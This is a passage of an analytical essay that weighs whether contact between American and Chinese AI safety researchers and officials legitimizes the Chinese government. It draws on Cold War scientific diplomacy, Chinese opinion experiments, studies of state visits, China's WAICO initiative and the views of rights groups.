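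Most contact between American and Chinese AI safety researchers has none of these features. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) counts AI safety papers with authors at American organizations. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner on these papers and has remained so since, although the count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because of incomplete data. A large majority of American AI safety research still has no foreign co-author.

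These co-authors usually find each other because one knows something the other needs. No minister selects them, and their employers appear in small type under the title. If any contact legitimized the Chinese state, critics should worry more about this steady output of papers than about five meetings in three years. Critics who object only to the meetings are presumably concerned about the ceremony. That position is more defensible, but it doesn't apply to most scientific contact.

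### Velikhov and the seismologists

In the Soviet Union, a scientist's foreign contacts changed what his government was willing to do. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to join him. The Reagan administration declined, partly because it said nobody could reliably verify a test ban. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev publicly offered on-site inspection, but Western governments had little reason to trust a Soviet leader's promise.

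Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, put the offer into practice through an agreement that the academy signed on 28 May 1986 with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group. It provided for seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site, staffed by scientists from both countries. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within range of the Semipalatinsk test site.

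In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts with Western scientists and doctors helped bring about the Soviet test moratorium and the acceptance of foreign monitoring, despite resistance from the Soviet military. In his account, the Soviet system was hard for outsiders to enter, but it was so centralized that one adviser with access to the leader could change policy quickly. Velikhov had that access, and the Americans strengthened his case because he could now point to foreigners with instruments on Soviet soil and ask what harm they had done.

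Velikhov had access to Gorbachev before he worked with the seismologists. He had been vice president of the academy since the 1970s and had traveled to London with Gorbachev in December 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. He also went to the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, but he might well have gone without the seismologists. Yao and Xue are in a similar position, since they were already influential and their foreign partners made that influence more useful.

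Abroad, the Soviet government gained credibility on one point, its willingness to let foreigners check. This helped American supporters of a test ban answer the complaint about verification. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests, although Congress dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit. Many of those members had wanted a ban for years, so the stations were not the only reason for the vote. In 1988 the two governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues say helped arms control.

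The state shared easily in Velikhov's gain because he held high office in a state academy and the stations needed official permission to open. Washington had not approved the arrangement, so the Soviet government benefited without American endorsement. But people could trust the seismic data without thinking better of one-party rule. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their equipment during the tests, which was a reminder that the Soviet government controlled the stations.

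This is a better precedent for joint testing of AI models than for joint statements. The stations let foreigners check something, and the Soviet government earned credit by tolerating it. Signing a consensus statement is a much smaller concession, so it should improve a government's reputation correspondingly less.

### When foreign contact makes a scientist suspect

While Velikhov was welcoming Americans in 1986, his fellow Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov was living under police guard in the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then become the country's most famous dissident. The government sent him to Gorky in January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan to Western journalists, and kept him there until December 1986. His Nobel Peace Prize and his admirers abroad may have protected him from harsher punishment, but they also helped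 officials portray him as a tool of foreign enemies. Velikhov had plenty of foreign contact too, but he used it to support the Soviet leader's policy.

Nothing comparable has happened publicly to a Chinese participant in the AI dialogues. But Beijing has become warier of letting its AI experts travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* notes that senior researchers at public institutions already faced limits.

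China's reported motives for restricting AI researchers' travel concern secrets more than opinions. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* says Beijing was first reported to advise against US travel in March 2025. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials feared that researchers would leak technical information, American companies would acquire Chinese know-how, or Washington would detain executives as leverage. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explains that separate rules, in effect since July 2026, restrict sending technical staff or giving technical guidance abroad in connection with prohibited exports. Depending on how officials read the rule, a scientist who explains a safety test to foreigners could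 come close to giving "technical guidance".

The message itself could also cause trouble. Chan points out that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones, so a Chinese scientist who comes home from London urging caution may seem to a suspicious colleague to be doing the Americans a favor. This is a guess about how people would react, but the same accusation is common enough in Washington, with the countries reversed.

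Some participants clearly still have official trust. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a notice published by Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, lists Xue among the speakers at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill on 30 April. Xue heads I-AIIG, which would hardly have publicized his part if he had expected trouble over it.

He may not be typical. Foreigners mostly meet the Chinese scientists whom the authorities trust to travel, so the visible participants will tend to look safe and well connected, however contact affects other scientists. A researcher who lost a promotion over a foreign workshop, or who declined the invitation as a precaution, does not appear on any list of signatories.

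Travel permits also affect how much standing the state gains. If every trip needs approval, onlookers can reasonably assume that Beijing chose to send each scientist who attends, even when the organizers invited him by name and he speaks only for himself. They may then give the government some credit for what he says, or trust him less because they suspect that someone vetted it. Online meetings and joint papers don't require a travel permit, but the rules on technical guidance may still apply.

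## Effects on audiences inside the rival state

The Chinese state also influences what its citizens hear about foreign contacts, because it owns or censors the press. Its leaders were using foreign admirers for publicity before they took power. Fang (2021) writes in *Praise from the International Community* that *Red Star over China* (1937), the American journalist Edgar Snow's book about Mao Zedong's revolutionaries, helped win them sympathy in the West and was also widely read in China. Critics of AI safety talks expect Chinese media to use famous foreign scientists in a similar way, to make the government look good to its own people.

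### Foreign praise in the Chinese press

Fang looked for foreign experts in 31 influential Chinese-language news outlets, including the People's Daily, the main television news program and several commercial newspapers. The search covered 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. A program picked out names that appeared close to words such as "professor" or "economist". Fang and three assistants then identified the foreigners and discarded quotations that criticized the government or only gave background. This left 2,076 favorable quotations from 723 experts.

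Of these experts, 41.2% were American and 11.2% were British, even though the same media were often hostile to the West. Fang takes this as a sign that the Party still wants Western approval. The Party's own outlets carried more of these quotations than commercial ones, averaging 67 each compared with 45. Commercial outlets may have been less willing to pay for foreign interviews, or less eager to take part in propaganda.

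Many quotations helped the government without mentioning China. The outlets quoted the economist Joseph Stiglitz most often, 97 times, partly for criticizing inequality in the United States. Fang reasons that readers trust people most when they talk about their own country, and cites a finding by the political scientist Haifeng Huang that Chinese citizens who think better of conditions abroad think worse of China. If Fang is right, an American scientist who tells a Beijing conference that American AI companies are reckless may be more useful to a Chinese editor than one who praises China's AI rules.

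A reader may well find a Harvard professor more convincing than one from the Party's own school, as Fang argues, but the study measured only the amount of praise and didn't test its effect on readers. Fang also suspects that such repetitive coverage may become less persuasive over time.

The study also excluded scientists and engineers, because the media mostly quoted them to explain technical matters without comment on politics. Many foreign participants in AI safety dialogues are computer scientists, so the study's count doesn't measure how often Chinese media quote people like them. The reason for the exclusion is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that editors in those years wanted foreign scientists mainly for their technical knowledge. But AI has become far more political since 2016, the last year in the sample.

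Foreigners have little control over how Chinese media use their words. In February 2019 the People's Daily published an article praising China under the name of Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand. She denied writing it, and the newspaper had in fact put it together from an interview she gave two months earlier. Refusing the interview, as some people said she should have, would have prevented that article, but Chinese outlets can also take quotations from the Western press and change their meaning. Fang suggests that scholars publish distorted quotations beside the originals. This would help foreign readers more than Chinese ones, who may never see the correction.

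### News of success and failure abroad

*The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* (Tan, Steinberg and McDowell, 2021) tested whether news about China's role abroad changes what Chinese people think of their government. It used three online experiments, each about a different project: the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of trade and construction in other countries; the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded; and China's gifts of COVID-19 vaccines.

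Each experiment randomly divided respondents into three groups. One group read only a brief mention of the project, another also read true facts that suggested success, and the third also read true facts that suggested failure. For the bank, the success text mentioned global praise and more than 70 member countries. The failure text mentioned international criticism and "several influential foreign countries" that had declined to join. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they were very satisfied with the central government's performance.

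| Project and date | Respondents | Average satisfaction without extra news | Change after news of success | Change after news of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road, April 2019 | 2,773 | 8.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| Infrastructure bank, July 2019 | 3,138 | 7.69 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Vaccine aid, April 2021 | 2,920 | 8.50 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

News of failure lowered satisfaction in all three experiments, although the result for the bank was statistically weaker. News of success had no detectable effect, and the margins of error make a rise of more than about 0.2 points unlikely in any of the three.

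Chinese respondents who learned that the world had praised a major national project were no more satisfied with their government than before. This is evidence against the claim that foreign approval makes Chinese people more loyal. If praise for a major project didn't raise their satisfaction, a report that foreign scientists attended a workshop in Shanghai probably won't either.

Tan and colleagues offer several explanations. Satisfaction was already high, so it had little room to rise. State media had also reported these projects' success for years, and some respondents may have taken more good news for propaganda. If the first two explanations are right, years of favorable coverage may have raised satisfaction before the experiments began, and testing the effect of one more message would not reveal that.

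The samples were younger and better educated than the Chinese public. Respondents may also have hidden their real opinions, though very few refused to answer the question about the government.

Tan and colleagues conclude that failure abroad hurts national pride, which then lowers satisfaction with the government, and they find little sign that economic worries contribute. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because respondents always rated the government before they answered the questions about pride. Dissatisfaction could therefore have made them report less pride.

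In *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid*, Shen and Huang (2026) tested foreign praise more directly. Early in 2026 they surveyed 2,954 Chinese internet users about China's foreign aid. Some read a message, adapted from the People's Daily, about grateful citizens of many countries saying "Thank you, China." Others read about the economic benefits of aid, competition with the West, global leadership or humanitarian duty. A comparison group read nothing or a single statistic.

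Foreign praise raised support for aid by 0.087 standard deviations, a small effect, after the researchers adjusted for differences between respondents. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 0.047, too small to distinguish from zero. Praise also did not clearly raise support when respondents had to weigh aid against spending at home. The message about competition with the West had a slightly larger effect than foreign praise, so a government that wants support for a program can appeal to rivalry instead of foreign approval.

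Shen and Huang measured support for foreign aid. They did not test whether their messages made people think better of the Communist Party, so the result bears more on a state's AI program than on its regime. It suggests that news of foreigners admiring Chinese AI safety work might slightly raise support for spending on that work. People might also be easier to persuade about AI safety than about aid, if they have heard less about it. The messages as a group had their largest effect, about 0.2 standard deviations, on respondents who said they never saw news about foreign aid, but there were very few of them, so the estimate is uncertain.

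### When foreign pressure raises support

Refusing contact with a government or criticizing it can also affect its support at home. In July 2011 President Obama met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan spiritual leader, whom Beijing accuses of trying to split China. Interviewers for the Asian Barometer, an international opinion survey, happened to be working across China at the time. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones's *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* uses this overlap as a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides people into groups much as random assignment would.

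The White House announced the meeting only a day ahead, and news of it filled the Chinese press on Sunday 17 July. Most people interviewed before Sunday could not have known about it, though some interviewed on Saturday may have heard the announcement. Gruffydd-Jones compared answers from the five days before with answers from the five days after. The main analysis included 1,212 of the 1,525 respondents from the two periods.

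In one question, people rated how democratic China is on a scale from 1 (completely undemocratic) to 10 (completely democratic). The average rating rose from 6.63 to 7.20 after the meeting. It rose from 6.77 to 7.66 among people with above-average national pride and hardly changed among the rest. The share of the prouder group who rated China 5 or higher rose by 11.6 percentage points.

In this survey, calling the country democratic is close to accepting its rulers' right to rule, though the two aren't the same. After the meeting, people were also more likely to say their political system deserved their support. Gruffydd-Jones was particularly interested in people who preferred democracy but thought China lacked it, since they had the clearest reason to want change. Among those who preferred democracy, the share who called China undemocratic fell from 9.8% to 5.0%.

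Gruffydd-Jones explains the result as a defensive reaction. People who identify strongly with their country take foreign attacks on it personally and respond by insisting on its good qualities. The press encouraged this interpretation. The People's Daily denounced the meeting and said "Western anti-China forces" were using the Dalai Lama as a tool. Foreign pressure can therefore raise support for the government it targets, at least when that government can shape how the public interprets it.

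The people interviewed before and after the meeting differed in age and interest in politics, which weakens the comparison. Gruffydd-Jones adjusted for these differences and checked how respondents rated democracy in Japan and India. Those ratings did not differ between the groups, which suggests that the later group was not simply more generous or better informed. Another weakness is that the survey did not cover Tibet or Xinjiang, where people might have reacted very differently.

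Other news could have affected the answers. On 18 July attackers killed people in Hotan, a city in Xinjiang, and newspapers reported it the next day. To check whether this explained the rise, Gruffydd-Jones repeated the comparison with each day of July as the dividing line. For people with high national pride, only 17 July produced a highly significant difference. This makes the attack a less likely cause, although the effects of two events so close together are hard to separate completely.

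Respondents may also have been more careful about what they told a stranger once the press was full of patriotic anger. After the meeting, they were no more likely to avoid questions and no less likely to admit having joined a collective protest. This is reassuring, but they could still have exaggerated in their answers.

The effect may also have been short-lived. Gruffydd-Jones still found it when comparing the 15 days before the meeting with the 15 days after, but a fatal train crash near Wenzhou on 23 July soon drew public attention away. Gruffydd-Jones replies that Chinese people hear about foreign pressure often enough for repeated short effects to matter. The People's Daily reported more than 200 incidents of human rights pressure between 1989 and 2011.

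These findings seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, whose respondents became less satisfied with their government when they learned that foreign countries had rejected its projects. The difference may lie in who explained the rejection. In the experiments, a survey company presented it as a project's failure, which gave people a reason to blame their government. In 2011 the state press presented the meeting as an attack on the nation, which gave people a reason to defend their country. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested the two accounts side by side on similar people.

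The effect of refusing AI talks may depend partly on how the Chinese press explains the refusal. Readers may blame Beijing if they are told that Washington stayed away because Beijing broke its promises, but they may rally to their government if they are told that Washington wants to keep China from developing AI. Party-controlled newspapers are much more likely to print the second explanation.

Refusing AI talks is a much weaker provocation than meeting the Dalai Lama, though. Beijing has spent decades teaching its citizens to see him as a threat to China's unity, and most of them don't see language models that way.

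### State visits and potential challengers

A visit could also strengthen a government without making anyone think better of it. Malis and Smith (2021), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, studied the people who might try to remove a leader, an audience that critics of engagement seldom mention. These people could be officers planning a coup, protesters deciding whether to go into the streets, or party factions considering switching sides. All of them want to know whether the leader is strong enough to survive, because backing a failed challenge can be dangerous.

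A president usually visits another leader hoping to get something in return, such as a trade deal or a vote at the United Nations. The visit wastes the president's valuable time if the leader loses power before delivering it. Potential challengers can therefore infer that the visitor, who has intelligence agencies to consult, expects the leader to last, and some of them then decide not to challenge the leader.

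Malis and Smith model this formally. Suppose a challenger would gain *g* if an attempt to remove the leader succeeded and lose *c* if it failed, and puts the chance of success at *p*. The attempt is worthwhile only if *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, so *p* must be greater than *c* / (*g* + *c*). If, for illustration, *g* is 3 and *c* is 2, the threshold is 40%. A visit that lowers the challenger's estimate from 45% to 35% would then prevent the attempt, even if the challenger despises the leader as much as before.

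Malis and Smith tested the argument on American presidents' meetings with foreign leaders from 1960 to 2013. After a meeting in either country, a leader's risk of losing office was an estimated 50% to 70% lower. The comparison controlled for economic growth, the leader's age, unrest, elections, American aid and other factors that outsiders could observe. The effect was largest for removal by unconstitutional means, such as coups. It was also larger when a visit was least expected.

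American relations with Anastasio Somoza, the dictator of Nicaragua, show what a visit adds to material help. He exchanged visits with American presidents four times between 1967 and 1971, and Nixon sent his secretary of state in 1973. As the rebellion against Somoza grew, the visits stopped, but American aid and covert help continued at high levels until he fell in 1979. Washington still wanted him to survive but, on Malis and Smith's reading, no longer wanted to be seen supporting him.

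Presidents also prefer to visit leaders who are already secure, as Malis and Smith (2019) explain in *A global game of diplomacy*. The 50% to 70% estimate could be adjusted for public signs of a leader's strength but not for what presidents knew privately. A president with good intelligence would tend to choose leaders who would have survived even if no challenger had noticed the visit. The true effect of the visits could therefore be a good deal smaller than the estimate.

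The model should apply less to a secure one-party state, where challengers already expect to lose. If everyone in the example puts the chance of success at 2%, a visit that lowers it to 1% changes nothing, because nobody was going to try. A large percentage fall in risk also matters less when the risk is small. In another invented example, a 60% reduction would lower a leader's annual risk of losing office from 20% to 8%, but a leader whose risk was already 1% would see it fall only to 0.4%.

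Meetings between American and Chinese leaders also reveal little about whether the Chinese leader will stay in power. An American president has to deal with whoever governs China, so challengers learn less from such a meeting than they would from a president's unexpected visit to a small country's embattled dictator. If an AI safety agreement would also bind the next Chinese leader, an American president could reasonably negotiate it without expecting the current leader to last.

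The argument could still matter inside the Party. Its senior members cannot speak openly to one another about the leader's weaknesses, and outsiders know even less. A rival within the Party who was unsure how strong the leader was might take a successful summit as evidence of strength. But that would protect one leader against others in the same party. Malis and Smith measured whether leaders stayed in office, and the Communist Party could replace its leader and continue to rule. Their finding is therefore much better evidence about the survival of leaders than about the survival of the regime.

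It also applies poorly to most AI safety contact. A visiting professor has no secret intelligence about a leader's hold on power and loses nothing if the leader falls, so potential coup plotters learn nothing about that hold from the visit.

### What people in China might hear about AI safety

None of these studies deals with AI safety. The effect of AI safety contact on Chinese public opinion is not established, nor is the amount of coverage it gets in Chinese domestic media. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) examines a separate question, how high-level visits affect the public abroad.

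Chinese news coverage in English is a poor guide to what people in China read, because China Daily and the English edition of Global Times are written mainly for foreigners. Fang used the Chinese edition of Global Times for this reason. Tsinghua University's Chinese notice about the London dialogue, which put Yoshua Bengio's name first, is better evidence of how an institution presents such contact at home, but probably few people without some connection to the university read it.

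Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that good news of this kind raises satisfaction with the government by at most about 0.2 points out of 10 among people who hear it. If news of AI safety contact had that effect and 2% of the public heard about a scientists' statement, average satisfaction would rise by 0.004 points. If 80% heard about a leaders' summit on AI, it would rise by 0.16 points, as much as news of failure lowered it in two of the three experiments. On this evidence, a summit could raise satisfaction modestly, but unofficial talks could hardly raise it at all.

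The effect on audiences depends on what they hear as well as how many of them hear it. Foreign scientists bring warnings and calls for stricter rules to AI safety dialogues, and an editor who wants foreign praise would find these hard to use. The easiest story would be that China is taking part responsibly while American companies race ahead. That story would flatter the government even if no foreigner had praised it, and a scientist who criticized only American companies would have supplied the part about them.

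Foreign participants can make that story harder to write. A speaker who criticizes American companies in Beijing could make the same demand of Chinese companies in the same sentence, so an editor would have to cut part of the sentence to leave that out. Organizers could also publish the full remarks in Chinese as soon as the meeting ends. This would not stop a newspaper from inventing an article, as Shipley's experience shows, but Chinese colleagues would at least have the original.

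If praise for China's AI safety work did reach the public, it would probably help the AI program more than the regime. A citizen worried about chatbots might be slightly reassured to learn that foreign experts respect Chinese testing. Shen and Huang's results suggest that the effect would be small and might disappear when people had to choose between spending on AI and on other needs, such as hospitals.

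News about China's leadership on AI could also hurt the government. The international AI organization that China sponsored in July 2026 resembles the infrastructure bank in the experiments, since people can judge it by who joins. If Chinese citizens learned that major powers had stayed out, and saw this as China's failure, some might become less satisfied with the government. The government has a strong incentive to prevent that by saying little about the absent countries or accusing them of hostility.

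Chinese AI researchers resented the NeurIPS conference's short-lived rule against papers from sanctioned companies. Their reaction resembles the defensive one that Gruffydd-Jones describes, but it was directed at the conference and doesn't show that they came to think better of the Chinese government.

Researchers could measure the effect on the public with an experiment like those of Tan and colleagues. One group would read nothing about AI diplomacy. Others would read that foreign scientists had met Chinese colleagues, that they had praised China's safety work, or that foreign governments had refused to meet. Half of the people who read about the refusal would see a neutral explanation, and half the kind that state media give. All participants would then rate the central government and its AI program separately.

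Judging by the margins of error in Tan and colleagues' results, the study would need between 4,000 and 5,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change of 0.1 points out of 10. That is about five times as many as they had. If a smaller study found no change, both sides could go on believing what they already did.

Even a large survey of internet users would miss the officials who work on AI. Some of these officials hear about unofficial meetings from the Chinese participants rather than from the press. An official who knows that the foreigners came to ask for limits on AI development is unlikely to mistake their visit for praise of the Party.

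## Effects on audiences abroad

Foreigners can hear about AI safety contact from sources that Beijing doesn't control, and different groups could respond in different ways. Members of the public might decide that China's leader is someone their country can work with, and stop pressing their politicians to be tough on him. A government outside the US-China rivalry might conclude that nobody will punish it for buying Chinese AI or copying Chinese rules. Scientists and companies might take contact as a sign that Chinese laboratories and models are safe, and start working with them. People who have suffered under the Chinese government, including exiles, are unlikely to think better of it, but they might conclude that other countries have stopped caring, and either fall silent or campaign against the talks.

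### What a leader's visit does to foreign opinion

The best evidence about foreign publics concerns visits by national leaders. Goldsmith and colleagues used the Gallup World Poll, a yearly survey that covers more than 160 countries. They found 86 visits that happened to occur while Gallup was interviewing people in the host country. The visits were by 15 leaders from nine countries, including China, to 38 host countries. The study compared people interviewed in the five days before the first day of a visit with people interviewed in the five days after that day, using 32,456 respondents. The survey asked whether respondents approved of the job performance of the visiting country's leadership.

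Like the study of Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama, this is a natural experiment, because state visits are not scheduled around Gallup's surveys. The researchers compared respondents only with others interviewed around the same visit, then pooled the results. The two groups had mostly similar backgrounds, and adjusting for the differences hardly changed the estimate.

Approval of the visiting leader rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and disapproval fell by 1.4. The rise equals about 41% of the typical yearly change in foreign approval of a leader. It lasted up to about 20 days. If it held steady for that long and then vanished, it would add only about 0.13 points to the leader's average approval over the year (2.3 × 20 / 365).

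News coverage seems to matter a lot. For 17 of the visits, the researchers could not confirm that the media had covered any public outreach, such as a tour, a meeting with citizens or a televised press conference. Approval did not detectably change after those visits, but it rose clearly after the others. Visits that attract coverage may also differ in other ways, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

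The study applies best to summits such as Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, though a long-serving leader should expect a smaller gain in approval. Leaders in their first year in office gained roughly twice as much as those who had served five years or more. The survey question was also about a leader's performance, and someone can think Xi does his job well without believing that his party has a right to rule.

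The result applies poorly to scientists' meetings. A visiting professor isn't the leader Gallup asks about, and most workshops get no television coverage, which makes them more like the 17 visits that had no detectable effect. The researchers excluded trips on which a leader attended only a multilateral meeting, so Wu Zhaohui's trip to Bletchley Park would not have counted even if China's president had gone instead. They also studied opinion only in the host country, although critics who say that talks legitimize China are often thinking of audiences in third countries, such as a viewer in Nairobi who sees Xi in Washington.

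Some critics still believe that scientists' appearances help Beijing. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong, 2026) describes a Chinese diplomatic campaign to shape the rules for AI and mentions the April 2026 panel on Capitol Hill at which two Chinese experts spoke by video. According to Wong, they promoted China's contributions to AI safety. It is not known whether anyone who watched came to think better of the Chinese government.

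### Governments outside the rivalry

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China sponsored in July 2026, is the natural place to look for an effect of safety contact on other governments. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the founders included Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Russia, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Nine more countries joined the original 29 within a month, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

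Analysts attribute WAICO's appeal mostly to what China can supply. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would gain little support without models such as Kimi K3, which users can download, modify and run much more cheaply than the leading American ones. Veronika Blablová, quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), also thinks countries are attracted by the prospect of getting AI capabilities. Indonesia seems to have had a diplomatic motive as well. According to ANTARA, the national news agency, membership fits the country's tradition of dealing with several major powers and could strengthen its credibility in the G20 and in Southeast Asia.

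None of these accounts gives China's acceptance at Western safety forums as a reason for joining WAICO. It could still have influenced officials who didn't mention it, and the timing neither confirms nor rules this out. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, after the Bletchley and Seoul summits but ten months before Trump and Xi agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails". That agreement may have reassured a few governments before they signed, but it can't have prompted the proposal.

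A more plausible effect is that American contact with Beijing makes it harder for Washington to ask other countries to keep their distance. In the summer of 2026 the State Department drafted a letter to 35 partner countries, warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web reports that the draft named neither China nor WAICO and that Washington had not sent it. If Washington sends such a letter, a government that wants to belong to both camps can answer that the United States has its own AI dialogue with China. David Rivkin made the same kind of argument about Syria, and it works even if nobody admires the Chinese government. But it applies only to official dialogue, because a workshop between professors would not be a credible precedent for a foreign minister to cite.

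Countries can also use Chinese technology without accepting Chinese rules. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) found in May that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively without endorsing Beijing's vision of state control. They had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions either, though some did so two months later by signing the WAICO agreement. Basu compares AI with the internet, where controls on content have spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, mainly for domestic reasons. Governments that want to censor chatbots would probably do so whether or not China attended safety summits.

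Countries that join WAICO accept some of the Chinese government's wording. Lingua Sinica traces the agreement's promise of a "people-centered approach" to an initiative that Xi announced in 2023. The phrase is so vague that it requires little of signatories. Technical standards may matter more, because they can determine who controls data and what access the state gets. Global Voices' *West-to-east energy, east-to-west computing* (2026) describes a September forum in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, for members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional bloc that includes China, Russia and Central Asian states. Officials there want Chinese standards to become a "priority reference" for Central Asian infrastructure. If that happens, it will be through training, certification and construction in a forum that no Western government runs.

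Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, expects a slower effect. He argues in the CEIAS collection that training officials and coordinating research gradually change what governments accept as best practice, and that WAICO's members could then promote China's approach elsewhere. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar, told Eco-Business, in *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, that the idea of China using technical assistance to impose its values was "a far-fetched fantasy". WAICO's record is still too short to settle the disagreement.

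Several writers also say that China's message has gained legitimacy abroad, but their evidence concerns causes other than safety forums. DFRLab (2026), a research group at the Atlantic Council, attributes the gain in UN bodies to Chinese positions reflecting developing countries' priorities. Basu says China's efforts at the UN help to legitimize its state-centered approach, but also reports that the approach has not won wholesale acceptance. The claim that safety forums make third countries more willing to adopt Chinese AI or rules is therefore, for now, only an assertion. Better evidence would be a procurement file or a parliamentary debate in which officials cited China's part in a safety summit as a reason to trust a Chinese system.

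### Scientists and companies

Companies need little official reassurance. The Next Web reports more than three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, while Chatham House reports nearly one billion in total. These figures are hard to reconcile, but both are large, and a company can download a model without knowing or caring whether its developer has attended a safety dialogue.

Safety contact could matter more to a cautious buyer, such as a hospital, that mistakes a developer's attendance for certification. This mistake could cause harm. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She also thinks WAICO could help if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

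Researchers seem to choose partners without waiting for their governments' approval. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration while cooperation between the governments broke down.

### What the convener gains

A summit can give legitimacy to its host as well as its guests. In the week before the Bletchley summit, PoliticsHome quoted Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative on AI, as writing that discussing AI risks had to be a "truly global conversation" that included countries with which Britain had "profound differences". A declaration signed only by allies would have looked like another Western communiqué.

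Supporters made the same argument afterward. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, called the Bletchley Declaration a clear sign of progress because global problems of this kind need China's agreement. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, credited Britain with using its "convening power" to serve as a bridge between Washington and Beijing, and reported that China's leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in AI governance. Britain had treated China as an important AI power, and China in return helped Britain present a British summit as a world event.

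China's participation could also make a summit less attractive to others. While Britain was planning the 2023 summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, held a small workshop on what the event should achieve. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim report that several people at the workshop saw a rare chance to include China, which would be more likely to accept rules it had helped to write. But they warn that inviting China might make other states and nongovernmental bodies less enthusiastic, and that participants might disagree more and avoid some subjects with Chinese representatives in the room. They suggest asking the other likely guests for their views on inviting China.

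The United States and the European Union were among the final signatories, so the list gives no sign that China drove others away. Attendance is a crude measure of enthusiasm, though, and Britain's allies may have found the invitation easier to accept because its welcome to China was only partial.

Britain probably gained much more among governments and specialists than among its own voters. Goldsmith and colleagues studied visits by popular foreign leaders to unpopular hosts, who had the most to gain, and found no evidence that the hosts' approval rose.

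China is the convener of WAICO. Caster complains that Serbia, a European state, is "lending early legitimacy" to the organization by joining it. China's signature did the same for Bletchley. An American signature would give WAICO far more legitimacy, and Xue told Eco-Business that he was sure China would welcome American help in training people in developing countries. Critics therefore have more reason to worry about American officials attending a Chinese organization's events than about Chinese officials attending a British one's. Governments that want to talk without building up either side's institutions can use the UN, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

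### Exiles and rights groups

Few exiles or rights groups seem to have spoken publicly about AI safety talks specifically, and those who have did not ask governments to refuse them. The fullest statement comes from the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang, who accepts in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that the dangers of advanced AI make some cooperation "not only desirable but necessary". She worries that American negotiators will mistake Beijing's position for the views of the Chinese people.

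In a survey Wang cites, 69% of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. She warns against taking such figures at face value in a country that silences critics. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a proposed national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang writes that talks that treat the government's priorities as the whole country's concerns risk "reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices".

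This objection is closer than most to the strict meaning of legitimacy, because it concerns who may speak for China. Negotiators can largely meet it by bargaining with the government over what its laboratories do, as they would with any government, without describing the result as what Chinese people want.

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American group, recommended Wang's article a week later. In *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026), HRF urged "clear-eyed caution". Like Wang, it set a condition for cooperation, saying that AI guardrails "cannot come at the expense of ignoring the CCP’s censorship, surveillance, and repression".

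Uyghur groups have said more about Chinese AI than about AI diplomacy. The Uyghur Transitional Justice Database's *China's Growing Global Influence* (2026) warns universities and businesses against choosing Chinese models on price and performance alone, because users may not realize that a model has left out politically sensitive facts. The World Uyghur Congress, an exile organization, joined an open letter to Xi before his September visit to Washington. The Tribune's *World Uyghur Congress weekly brief highlights women's meeting* reports that the letter called for the release of prisoners, changes to repressive laws and an end to the intimidation of exiles, but reports no demands about AI talks.

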